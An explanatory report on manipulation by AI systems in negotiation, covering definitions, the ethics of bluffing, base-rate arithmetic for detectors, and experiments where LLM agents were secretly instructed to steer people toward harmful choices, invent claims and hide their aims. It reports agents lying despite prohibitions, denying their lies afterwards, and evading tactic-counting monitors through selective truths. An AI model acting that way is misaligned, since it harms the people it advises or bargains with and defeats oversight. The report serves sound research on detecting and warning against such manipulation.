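# Detecting manipulation by an AI system in negotiation and contracting

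## Manipulation in negotiation and what each party can see

Negotiation is the exchange of offers and information between parties who want different things but may both gain from a deal. AI systems can now do much of this work. Most of them are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Some act as AI agents, which make and accept offers on behalf of a person or firm, and others only advise whoever does the bargaining. If an AI system misleads or pressures the other party (the counterparty), that party would like to find out before signing, while it can still walk away, or failing that, soon enough afterwards to do something about it.

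### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a bakery wants a second-hand delivery van, and the dealer's AI agent is asking €18,000 for one.

Persuasion means changing a belief or a choice by argument, information or framing. "We put in a new gearbox in March, and here is the invoice" is honest persuasion, because the bakery can read the invoice and decide for itself what a new gearbox is worth.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. "Another buyer has offered €18,500 for the van" is deceptive if no such buyer exists. A true statement can also deceive. "It hasn't broken down once since March" is misleading if the van has sat unused in the yard since then.

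*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines coercion as changing the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing costs. For example, the leasing company might tell the bakery, "Sign today, or we stop servicing the two vans you already lease from us." This threat can work even if the bakery believes nothing false.

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, without giving reasons that the target can weigh. "I've kept my manager waiting all week because you seemed serious, so please don't make me look foolish" contains no information about the van and would work through guilt. If an AI agent says it, it is probably also untrue. The categories overlap. Persuasion can be honest or manipulative, and most deception in a negotiation is also manipulative, since the target cannot properly weigh a false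 reason.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Most of the proposals surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Nagging and guilt trips are done openly, so a definition based on hidden influence excludes them. They need not create a false belief, so defining manipulation as trickery does not obviously cover them either. Defining it as pressure covers them but excludes pure misdirection. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. The definition above also combines two alternatives and, like others of this type, does not explain what they have in common.

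The choice of definition matters to anyone building a detector, meaning a person, program or AI model that judges whether a message or deal involved manipulation. Pressure often shows in the wording of a message, but establishing trickery usually requires facts from outside it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Definitions like this are the hardest to check, because somebody has to know the objective to apply them with confidence.

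### Is bluffing manipulation?

Manipulation is hard to detect in negotiation because a good deal of concealment is normal. Each party has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who could get a kilo of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a seller who could sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off, and an even split would be $1.50. But a seller who learns the buyer's limit and hides their own can hold out for $1.95, so both sides have a reason to hide or misstate their limits. Better procedures can't fully solve this problem, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no bargaining procedure that people would join willingly and answer truthfully can, in general, guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

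The best-known defence of bluffing in business is Albert Carr's 1968 essay. The extracts in University of Arkansas' *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* show that he compared it to bluffing in poker and held that business has the ethics of a game. On a common reading of the comparison, players consent to rules that allow lies. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, thinks such consent is possible but sees no sign that negotiators generally give it. People who haggle with a car dealer, for example, may hate the lies but put up with them.

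Strudler also defends bluffing by appeal to assumption of risk. A person who knowingly and voluntarily enters a practice where lies about limits are common cannot reasonably complain about being told one, provided that it is fair to expose that person to the risk. In his example, a puritan joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to any lying, and the other players may still bluff him. Strudler adds that bluffing is useful because a party that reveals its limit first risks being exploited, whereas when both sides exaggerate, each can gradually infer the other's limit. But he does not extend the defence to lies told to a naive counterparty who has no idea they are coming, and he holds that lies about material aspects of the deal, such as the condition of the goods, may be unfair in a way that lies about a limit are not.

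Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* takes the contrary view, that a lie in business negotiation is no less wrong than a lie elsewhere. Replying to Strudler in *An unreasonable assumption* (2025), Sherwood disputes both that negotiators accept the risk of being deceived and that bluffing is useful. Employees negotiate because their jobs require it, and a couple buying a first home can hardly opt out, so they don't choose the risk. Strudler's own example of a bluff was a Madrid taxi driver who, hoping to start a haggle, told him he had too many boxes for the cab. Strudler believed him and rented a car, so the driver lost the fare. Sherwood also argues that negotiators move without noticing from claims about their intentions ("I won't go above £10,000") to claims about their bank balance ("£10,000 is all I have") and claims about a third person (the seller's reply that someone else has offered more).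 Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, argue more mildly that deception about limits is a regrettable feature of business negotiation and that Strudler was wrong to call it benign.

Sherwood's slide is a serious problem for a detector because wording alone will not separate a bluff about a limit from a lie about a fact. The distinction still holds in clear cases. If the dealer lies about the gearbox, the bakery gets a different van from the one it agreed to buy, whereas a lie about the dealer's lowest price means the bakery gets the van it expected but pays more than it had to.

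Professional rules for American lawyers roughly follow that division, though contract law has its own tests. The rule in Kansas Courts' *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* forbids knowingly false statements of material fact. Its commentary says that, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's settlement intentions ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. According to ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game*, an American Bar Association opinion lets a lawyer play down a client's willingness to compromise, but not tell a union that a benefit would cost an extra $100 per employee when the true figure is $20. But the same article opens with a car owner who claims to have a higher offer from someone else, and treats this as ordinary bargaining. Sherwood would call it a lie if the offer did not exist. The bakery's invented rival buyer is therefore a disputed case.

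Surveys suggest that ordinary people also distinguish withholding information from misrepresenting it. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 Americans how willing they would be to authorise 17 tactics, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Tough bargaining, such as an extreme opening demand, averaged 5.2, and withholding information, which included hiding one's real bottom line, averaged 5.1. Misrepresentation averaged 3.7 and the strategic use of anger, disgust or disappointment 3.4, so many respondents were lukewarm about these tactics but didn't rule them out. Half the sample was told to imagine programming an agent to negotiate for them, and this group endorsed deceptive tactics somewhat more than people who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 against 3.86). Although these answers concern imagined deals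 and predate the current generation of AI agents, they are evidence against assuming that people will give their agents stricter ethics than their own.

Strudler's defence is also weaker in some AI cases, because it depends on the target knowing what sort of encounter they are in. Someone who mistakes a dealer's chatbot for a neutral help service has not knowingly accepted the risk of a bluff.

### What the suspecting party holds and lacks

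How much a party can find out depends on the AI's role in the negotiation. An AI agent may negotiate with a person or with another AI agent, or an AI may advise one of the parties. An AI adviser can harm the person it advises if it has a hidden objective (a goal that it pursues in the conversation but does not disclose). The arrangement can also harm a counterparty who never learns that an AI was involved.

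| Situation | What the suspecting party holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A person faces an AI agent | The transcript, if the person kept one; the contract text; the person's own valuation from before the talks; later performance | The agent's instructions, its reasoning logs, its conversations with other customers |
| An AI agent faces another AI agent | All of these, usually with a complete transcript, plus its own agent's instructions and whatever reasoning it logged | The other agent's instructions, reasoning logs and other conversations |
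| A user suspects their own AI adviser | The questions and the advice; the contract text; the user's earlier valuation; how the deal turned out | The adviser's instructions, any payment behind them, its reasoning logs, what it told other users |
| A person faces someone whom an AI coaches | The messages that person sent; the contract text; an earlier valuation; later performance | The coaching itself, the AI's instructions and logs, often even the knowledge that an AI took part |

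Reasoning logs record the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. These logs might contain a plan to mislead, but the party that runs the model holds them.

The items in the middle column are useful for different things. A transcript shows the words used, and the contract shows whether a spoken promise made it into the terms. An earlier valuation helps only if the party wrote it down before the talks began, because a successful manipulator changes what the target thinks the thing is worth, and the target may later remember having always thought so. The van's later performance can expose a lie about the gearbox but will rarely expose one about a rival buyer, since the van runs equally well whether or not the rival existed. To detect a lie about a rival, the bakery would need the dealer's other conversations, which might show the agent telling six customers on the same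 morning that each had been outbid.

Manipulation by a party's own AI adviser may be the worst case, even though it seems the most comfortable, because the party doesn't expect opposition as it would from an opponent. In the experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues, participants asked an LLM for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful objective. The researchers note that users may experience such replies simply as helpful advice. A business whose purchasing assistant secretly favours one supplier would be in the same position, with no exchange of offers to make it suspicious.

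### Four questions for a detector

"Was the bakery manipulated?" combines several questions that need different evidence, and a yes to one does not settle the others. A detector may report whether a message used a tactic, whether a statement was false, whether anyone intended the effect, or whether the message changed the deal.

Suppose a dealer writes, "Another buyer has offered €18,500, and I can hold the van only until noon." A detector could flag the urgency from the transcript alone, because a tactic, meaning a named technique of influence such as flattery or urgency, is visible in the words. But if the buyer and the deadline are real, the message is useful news that an honest dealer ought to pass on, and judging it false requires facts about the other buyer.

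Intention is harder again. The dealer may have told the agent to invent rivals. The agent may also have mixed up two vans in its records. Training offers a further route: Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for bargaining profit, and it became a stronger negotiator and a less honest one. An inspector reading the instructions of such an agent might find no order to lie. (What "intention" can mean for an AI system is a matter of formal definition, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take words like "lying" as metaphor.)

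Then there is the deal itself. Had the bakery already decided to pay €18,000, the message changed nothing.

Smith, Guo and colleagues measured all four separately, which shows how much access each measurement requires. They instructed one AI agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another. In three settings, the target was a reviewer that had grounds to reject a request. In the fourth, the two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users.

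- For tactics, LLM graders read the transcripts. Appeals to authority appeared in 87% of the persuasion runs.
- For falsehood, graders compared statements with the scenario documents. In the three review settings, 57% of persuasion runs contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade fabrication, against 3.5% of runs without any instruction to influence.
- For intention, the researchers asked the agent after each run whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Among agents that had made false claims under the deception instruction, the share that admitted it ran from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
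- For effect, they compared many runs with a baseline. Agents told to negotiate fairly got their preferred meeting time in 2.7% of runs, and agents told to deceive got it in 69.7%.

A counterparty in a real deal can do the first of these and parts of the second. It has no scenario documents that record the truth. It can question the other side's agent, but the spread from 18% to 100% makes an agent's own account poor evidence. It also cannot run the same negotiation a hundred times with an honest opponent.

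The falsehood measure missed some unsupported claims even when the documents were available. In the code review setting, agents won approval by asserting things they could not have known about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these claims, so the graders did not count them as false, and the reviewing agent repeated them as fact. Such claims are common in negotiations ("our other clients see savings in the first quarter").

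A party also can't tell from the price whether the other side misled it. In simulations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, an LLM buyer and an LLM seller exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. In some runs, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a range for its opponent's. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candour. Across five models, the ratings averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the grade for "misleading but technically true". In one exchange, a seller whose true minimum was $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 and called that a fair price. Yet the informed side got the worse deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, an uninformed buyer took 70% of the available gain and an uninformed seller 68%, because uninformed agents opened aggressively while informed agents opened softly and conceded more. A counterparty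 who judged honesty by these results, without knowing both true limits as the judge did, would have cleared the side that was misleading it.

A party can just as easily see manipulation where there is none. In retail price negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker AI agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. An overpayment of that size may only reflect a weaker agent.

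### Precision, recall and the base rate

Any detector will sometimes be wrong, and the harm its errors do depends on how common manipulation is. Recall is the share of actual cases that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The base rate is the share of examined messages or deals that are actual cases.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 messages are deceptive, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the deceptive messages and 90% of the honest ones.

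| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is 45 out of 140, or 32%, so about two alarms in three accuse an honest message. The absence of an alarm is better evidence, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged messages are deceptive. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

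The same detector has a precision of 90% when tested on a collection in which half the messages are deceptive, but only about 8% at a base rate of 1%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on real correspondence. To reach 90% precision at the 5% base rate with recall unchanged, the detector could raise only 5 false alarms among the 950 honest messages, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

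False alarms are more likely in long negotiations. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 honest messages is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A firm that broke off talks at the first alarm would therefore break off most negotiations of this length with honest counterparties.

There is no established base rate for deception in negotiations, partly because people disagree about whether bluffing counts. If every misleading hint about a reservation price counts as deception, the rate among bargaining agents like those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues would be high, and most alarms would be correct but would concern conduct that many negotiators accept. If only false statements about the goods or the terms count, cases would be rarer and more serious, and a detector would need a much lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

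## Experiments on whether people notice, and whether warnings help

The bakery's owner reads the dealer's messages and decides what to believe, so the owner is the first person who could detect manipulation. Psychologists have long measured how well people detect other people's lies. More recently, several research groups have tested how people fare against AI systems with a hidden objective, and a few have tested whether an on-screen warning helps.

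### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled research on 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they were inclined to believe what they were told. Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard the person they are dealing with as honest.

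An unaided person therefore detects deception with a recall of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. If 5% of the dealer's messages are deceptive, the formula in the previous section gives a precision of about 6%, so a message that the owner thinks is a lie is only slightly more likely to be one than any other message.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis of individual judges by the same two researchers. Experienced judges did no better than novices. Scores clustered near the average, and the best (about 75%) was no higher than lucky guessing would produce among so many people. A firm therefore probably can't rely on its most experienced negotiator to detect manipulation by reading the transcript.

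Two common explanations for such poor results are that people look for the wrong signs and that liars give off few reliable ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and also found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). This habit is unhelpful against an LLM, which can write fluently about a van whether or not its claims are true.

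The judges in the laboratory knew that some statements were lies and were looking for them, whereas the bakery's owner may not be looking for lies at all. But the owner can ask for the gearbox invoice, which a judge working only from the speaker's words cannot do.

### Whether people notice a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions to talk over with an AI agent. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Each decision had four options. One suited the stated needs and budget, and the others were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a low entry price and an expensive subscription. The rest chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, and also had one good option and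 three harmful ones. Everyone rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

The agent was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version was told to serve the user. The manipulative version was told to steer the user covertly towards one of the harmful options, and was promised 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best. The third version had the same hidden objective plus a list of 11 psychological tactics.

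In the purchases, participants switched to a harmful option (or from one harmful option to another) in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had the list, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The purchase figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, but those figures don't add up to 100% with the other outcomes.

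Because the neutral agent's rate was 28.3%, a bad decision is weak evidence of manipulation. If one agent in twenty were manipulative and people switched at these rates, only about one bad switch in ten would come from a conversation with a manipulative agent.

Sabour and colleagues counted participants' open comments that mentioned signs of influence, such as a feeling that the agent had an ulterior motive. For purchases, 5 of 38 people who had talked to the manipulative agent made such comments, as did 11 of 38 whose agent had the list of tactics and none of 40 with the neutral agent. For emotional decisions, the counts were 3 of 37, 4 of 41 and 1 of 39. Participants weren't asked whether they had noticed anything, and some presumably had doubts they didn't write down, so these are low estimates. Still, 87% of those who made purchases with the manipulative agent called it helpful.

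The list of tactics did not increase the harm. It may have made the agent easier to notice (11 people noticed with the list and 5 without), though with groups this small the difference could be chance. A wary buyer would not look for the tactics the agent used most. In purchases, 30% of its replies invited the user to imagine enjoying the product and 23% diverted attention from a drawback. Made-up evidence appeared in 4% and false urgency in 3%, so a buyer watching for invented facts and deadlines would have found nothing to object to in more than nine out of ten replies.

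Other researchers have moved closer to real purchases. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that an AI could shift consumers' preferences without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 readers choose an e-book that they would receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and used five leading models of the time to promote those books in different ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which.

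| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

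The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with zero for those who reported no bias. Scores were low mostly because people didn't notice any bias. Only 22.3% of people using the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80% of the time. Search users who reported bias were right 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The search scores imply that about 12% of search users reported bias, so the share reporting bias rose only from about 12% with search to 22% with the chatbot, even though the chatbot nearly tripled sales of sponsored books.

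The chatbot instructed to conceal its persuasive aim sold fewer sponsored books than the one without that instruction (40.7% against 61.2%), though still far more than the search engine. A seller's AI may therefore face a trade-off between pushing hard and staying unnoticed.

Learning afterwards which books were sponsored had little effect on whether participants kept theirs. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share that kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. The small drop may be reasonable, since the sponsored books were selected at random and were on average no worse than the rest. It also means that a buyer's satisfaction after a deal is weak evidence of whether the seller steered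 the choice.

### Tactic counts and actual influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives reason to doubt that counting the suspicious tactics in a transcript measures harm. A firm might have software do this counting if people seldom notice manipulation. The study included nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

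Participants first recorded an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for instance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics on some of these participants. For the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

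Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. Those in the policy experiments could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to a campaign group, and those in finance could stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. (The campaign groups and funds were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

An LLM judge checked each of the model's replies on public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal, so by this measure the first version was more than three times as manipulative. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often each version won over participants who started on the opposite side.

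| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI told to use manipulative tactics | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| AI given only the hidden goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| One-sided cards, no AI | 31% | 35% | 46% |

In public policy, both versions of the AI beat the cards, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The same was true of participants who already leaned the AI's way, whose opinions hardened in 56% of cases with one version and 55% with the other. A monitor that ranked these conversations by number of tactics would have rated one version far more dangerous, even though the two were about equally persuasive.

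Individual tactics predicted outcomes no more clearly. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with petitions or donations. These are correlations, and the causation may be reversed, since the model might have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

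Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the public policy conversations, where the instruction to use them made no detectable difference to beliefs. The instruction did make a difference in health, and in finance it hardened more existing opinions (49% against 42%), but there are no tactic counts for those conversations. The counts are also noisy. The LLM judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, and such errors tend to make any real link between tactics and outcomes harder to detect. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the frequency of tactics does not reliably predict success, but some tactics may still work well in some settings.

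In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with an AI that in some groups had a hidden incentive, and measured how much their beliefs changed. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. The scores did not correlate with the size of the belief change. LLMs that predicted the change directly did somewhat better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

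One reason may be that an AI can mislead people with selective truths without using a recognisable tactic. In the DeepMind policy experiments, more than 90% of the replies from the AI that was given only a goal contained none of the eight tactics, yet it persuaded 46% of its opponents. A dealer's agent could mention the van's new gearbox and clean interior but leave out the rust, and a count of tactics wouldn't detect the omission. Counting does record attempts to bypass someone's reasoning, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as harmful even when they fail. But the bakery also wants to know whether it overpaid, which a count of tactics can't show.

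Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed the manipulation. The closest evidence is how participants rated the AI on a scale from 1 to 5. In finance, they gave it about 3.5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective, and 3.8 for making it a priority to help them decide well for themselves. Both versions of the AI were secretly arguing for one fund, and the instruction to use manipulative tactics barely changed either rating.

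Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, so a test on British buyers may not reliably predict how Indian buyers would respond. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### The DISARM experiment

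DISARM is an interface that warns people during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built it after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. The prototype listed detected tactics in a detailed panel beside the chat, which people rarely used because there was too much to read. They preferred short labels attached to the message itself, with more detail on request.

In the final version, users see a notice after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small flag under each manipulative reply shows the type of pressure used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be working on the user, and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary laid out like a nutrition label gives figures for the whole conversation, such as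 the share of replies that used a tactic. It stays collapsed in a corner until the user opens it, and appears in full at the end.

The experiment had 488 American participants. Each rated how true eight statements seemed, from 0 to 100, then picked a topic from among those where their agreement and confidence were lowest. They exchanged seven to ten messages about it with an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent, adapted from Shen and colleagues' agent, had instructions to lead them towards a harmful view without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. All participants faced the same agent, but only 238 had DISARM.

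Among the 250 people without warnings, average agreement moved 15.3 points towards the agent's objective, from 37.5 to about 53, which took the group from mild disbelief to just past the midpoint. Among those with warnings, it moved 3.3 points, from 35.5 to about 39, which is 78% less. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the standard deviation among warned participants was 22.6 points, so some of them still moved a long way.

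Before each reply, the manipulating agent wrote a private plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM turned that plan into the warning. In effect, the warnings had perfect precision and recall, provided that the agent followed its plan. The bakery would have no access to these plans, since the dealer holds them. When Smith and colleagues piloted an automatic classifier that had only the text, it failed. The experiment therefore measures how much people benefit from accurate warnings, but doesn't test a working detector.

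There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. The researchers chose statements on which earlier participants had moved most, and let people discuss only topics on which they held weak views. They tested the flags, highlights and summary together, so the results don't show which of them had an effect. The outcome was also self-reported, and a participant who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit on a slider that the manipulation worked.

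Even perfect warnings changed people's plans to act on the AI's advice less than their opinions of the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust that the AI had good intentions was 5.0 without warnings and 3.5 with them. That is a gap of 0.84 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between questions. The gap was 0.85 for whether the AI was ethical, but only 0.52 for whether people planned to act on its advice. Some warned participants evidently came to distrust the AI but still planned to follow at least part of its advice.

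The warnings did not affect participants' confidence in their beliefs, which rose by about 11 points over the conversation in both groups. This happened even though the agent had planted or strengthened the belief among unwarned participants and hardly changed it among those who were warned. How certain a person feels after talking to an AI therefore doesn't indicate whether it has manipulated them.

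Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages that the warned participants sent. Participants challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5% of them, for instance by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. They disputed what it said in about 28%, tried to redirect it in 24% (for example, by asking for another point of view or refusing a suggestion), and offered no resistance in 40%. They asked for sources or proof in only 21 messages, about 1%, which is discouraging for negotiation, where asking to see the invoice is often the easiest way to expose a lie.

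People who resisted less tended to move further towards the agent's view (a correlation of 0.28), though this may only mean that persuadable people argue less. Challenging the AI's motives was not reliably linked to the direction in which people's beliefs moved, so the low rate of confrontation is not necessarily a failure. A buyer can reject a bad argument without questioning the AI's motives. The researchers did not classify the unwarned participants' messages, so it is unclear whether the warnings changed how people replied.

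A simpler warning did much worse in the e-book experiment. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that people learn from a label only that someone has an interest in the sale, whereas DISARM points to a particular sentence and explains how it works. The stakes also differed. DISARM's agent was pushing a harmful view, but a sponsored book may be good, and someone who picks it with the label visible has not obviously made a mistake.

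### Whether warnings breed distrust of honest advice

Every participant in the DISARM experiment was talking to a manipulative agent, so distrust was always the right response. An interface that made people believe less of everything would also have reduced the belief shift. To find out whether the warnings help people recognize manipulation or just make them more suspicious, researchers would have to add an honest agent and run it both with and without warnings. If people who see the warnings discount the honest agent's advice as heavily as the manipulative agent's, the warnings are causing general suspicion, and the bakery would lose good deals along with bad ones.

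A realistic version would also need warnings that are sometimes wrong. About two in three alarms from the detector in the previous section's example were false, so an owner who distrusted every flagged message would mostly be distrusting honest ones, possibly including the dealer's true statement about the gearbox. Smith and colleagues also raise the risk that people stop paying attention to frequent warnings, which seems more likely if most are false.

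The existing studies offer only hints about whether warnings make people reject good advice. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, one of the 79 people with a neutral agent voiced suspicion, so people who get no warnings seem to rarely suspect honest advice. In DISARM, trust in AI assistants fell in both the warned and unwarned groups between the start of the study and the final debriefing, when everyone learned what the agent had been doing. But the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. That belief covers honest assistants too, but its decline falls well short of showing that a warned person would turn down a particular piece of good advice.

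Salvi and colleagues found a small effect of this type on products. In one group, the chatbot described every book neutrally but listed the sponsored ones first. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of this group who kept their book rather than take the dollar fell by 3.2 percentage points. Some of these people apparently valued their book less even though they had chosen it from a fair description.

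Warnings can also fail in the opposite direction. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A dealer who says "I should mention that I earn commission on this one" may seem candid, and the buyer may feel awkward about treating the advice as less reliable. An experiment with honest and manipulative agents could also test whether an AI adviser creates the same awkwardness.

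### From advice to bargaining

These AI experiments tested advice more than bargaining. Participants asked for help with a question or a choice, and the AI posed as a helper. The results therefore apply most directly to a user whose own AI adviser has a hidden objective, or to a customer who mistakes the dealer's chatbot for a neutral help service.

Open haggling differs in ways that could make manipulation easier or harder to notice. The owner already knows that the dealer's agent is seeking a higher price, so a warning about its motive would add little. This knowledge probably makes the owner more sceptical from the start, but scepticism doesn't reveal which statement is false. The owner needs to know whether the rival buyer exists and whether the gearbox is new. A flag reading "no evidence supports this claim" might help more than one reading "this message creates urgency", but neither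 the DISARM nor the e-book label experiment tested the first kind.

The measures would have to change as well. In an advice experiment, a participant reports a belief or picks an option, and the researchers know which option is harmful. In haggling, the harm might be a price €400 too high, or a deal the buyer should have refused. The price alone wouldn't show whether the buyer spotted the other side's bluffs, because it also depends on whether the buyer has an alternative and how early the other side concedes.

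Researchers have begun to study people who negotiate with AI. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which proposes using AI agents as a method in negotiation research, lists a study of people negotiating supply chain contracts with an LLM. It also summarises *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which groups of people and groups of LLM agents played the same bargaining games. Both kinds of group created about the same total gain, but the LLMs made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

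That comparison concerns bargaining style, and an LLM told to drive a hard bargain might behave quite differently. But it suggests that manipulation can be hard to notice from how a negotiation feels. If an AI agent's proposals usually seem acceptable, the other party is rarely prompted to re-examine the claims that came with them.

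## Tests of AI systems that look for manipulation in the text

The warnings in the DISARM experiment greatly reduced the manipulating agent's influence, but they were based on that agent's own plans. The bakery would need a detector that works from the dealer's messages alone. A second AI system is the obvious candidate, since it can read a long correspondence in seconds.

### How the detector works

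Someone first has to write a list of tactics with definitions. An entry for the bakery might read "False urgency: inventing or exaggerating a deadline or shortage to hurry the buyer."

The list then goes into a prompt for an LLM. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogues, includes a prompt for deciding whether a dialogue contains manipulation, identifying the main manipulator, and picking out the techniques that speaker used from a fixed list. A longer version adds five worked examples, three with manipulation and two without. The alternative is to train a smaller program, called a classifier, on dialogues that people have labelled. A small classifier might run on the bakery's own computer, so the correspondence wouldn't have to go to an outside company.

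The detector labels each message in the transcript, or gives the whole conversation a label or a score. If it gives a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm.

Finally, researchers compare the detector's labels with labels that people gave to the same text. The resulting precision and recall are relative to those people's judgement, so they depend on who the annotators are. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) used only annotators who scored at least 85% against existing labels in a qualifying test. Such a test removes careful annotators who define manipulation differently, as well as careless ones.

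### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label messages will agree on some of them by luck, especially if most messages are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

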